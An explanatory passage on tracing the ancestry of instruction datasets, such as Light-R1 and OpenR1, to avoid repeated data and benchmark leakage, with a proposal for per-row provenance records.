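Builders can't limit repeats they don't know about. Li and colleagues recommend checking a dataset's ancestry before adding it to a mixture. For example, someone who has already chosen Light-R1 should avoid adding its ancestor OpenR1. Comparing lists of ancestors takes far less computation than comparing millions of rows, and it can reveal a connection even if rewriting has changed the text completely.

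A path from a benchmark to a dataset doesn't prove that the dataset contains the benchmark's questions. Li and colleagues list 32 such paths across five benchmarks, but found exact copies of test questions in only 19 of these cases. Nine datasets have a path from SciBench, a science benchmark, but only two contained exact copies. A builder who rejected every dataset with such a path would discard a lot of usable material.

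Records for individual rows would be more useful. Each row could include the original instruction's identifier, its source dataset and any rewriting it went through. A builder could then count repeats and remove leaked questions even after several rounds of derivation, although older datasets would still have gaps in their records. Adding these fields while building a dataset takes little work compared with the manual tracing that Huang and colleagues had to do afterwards.
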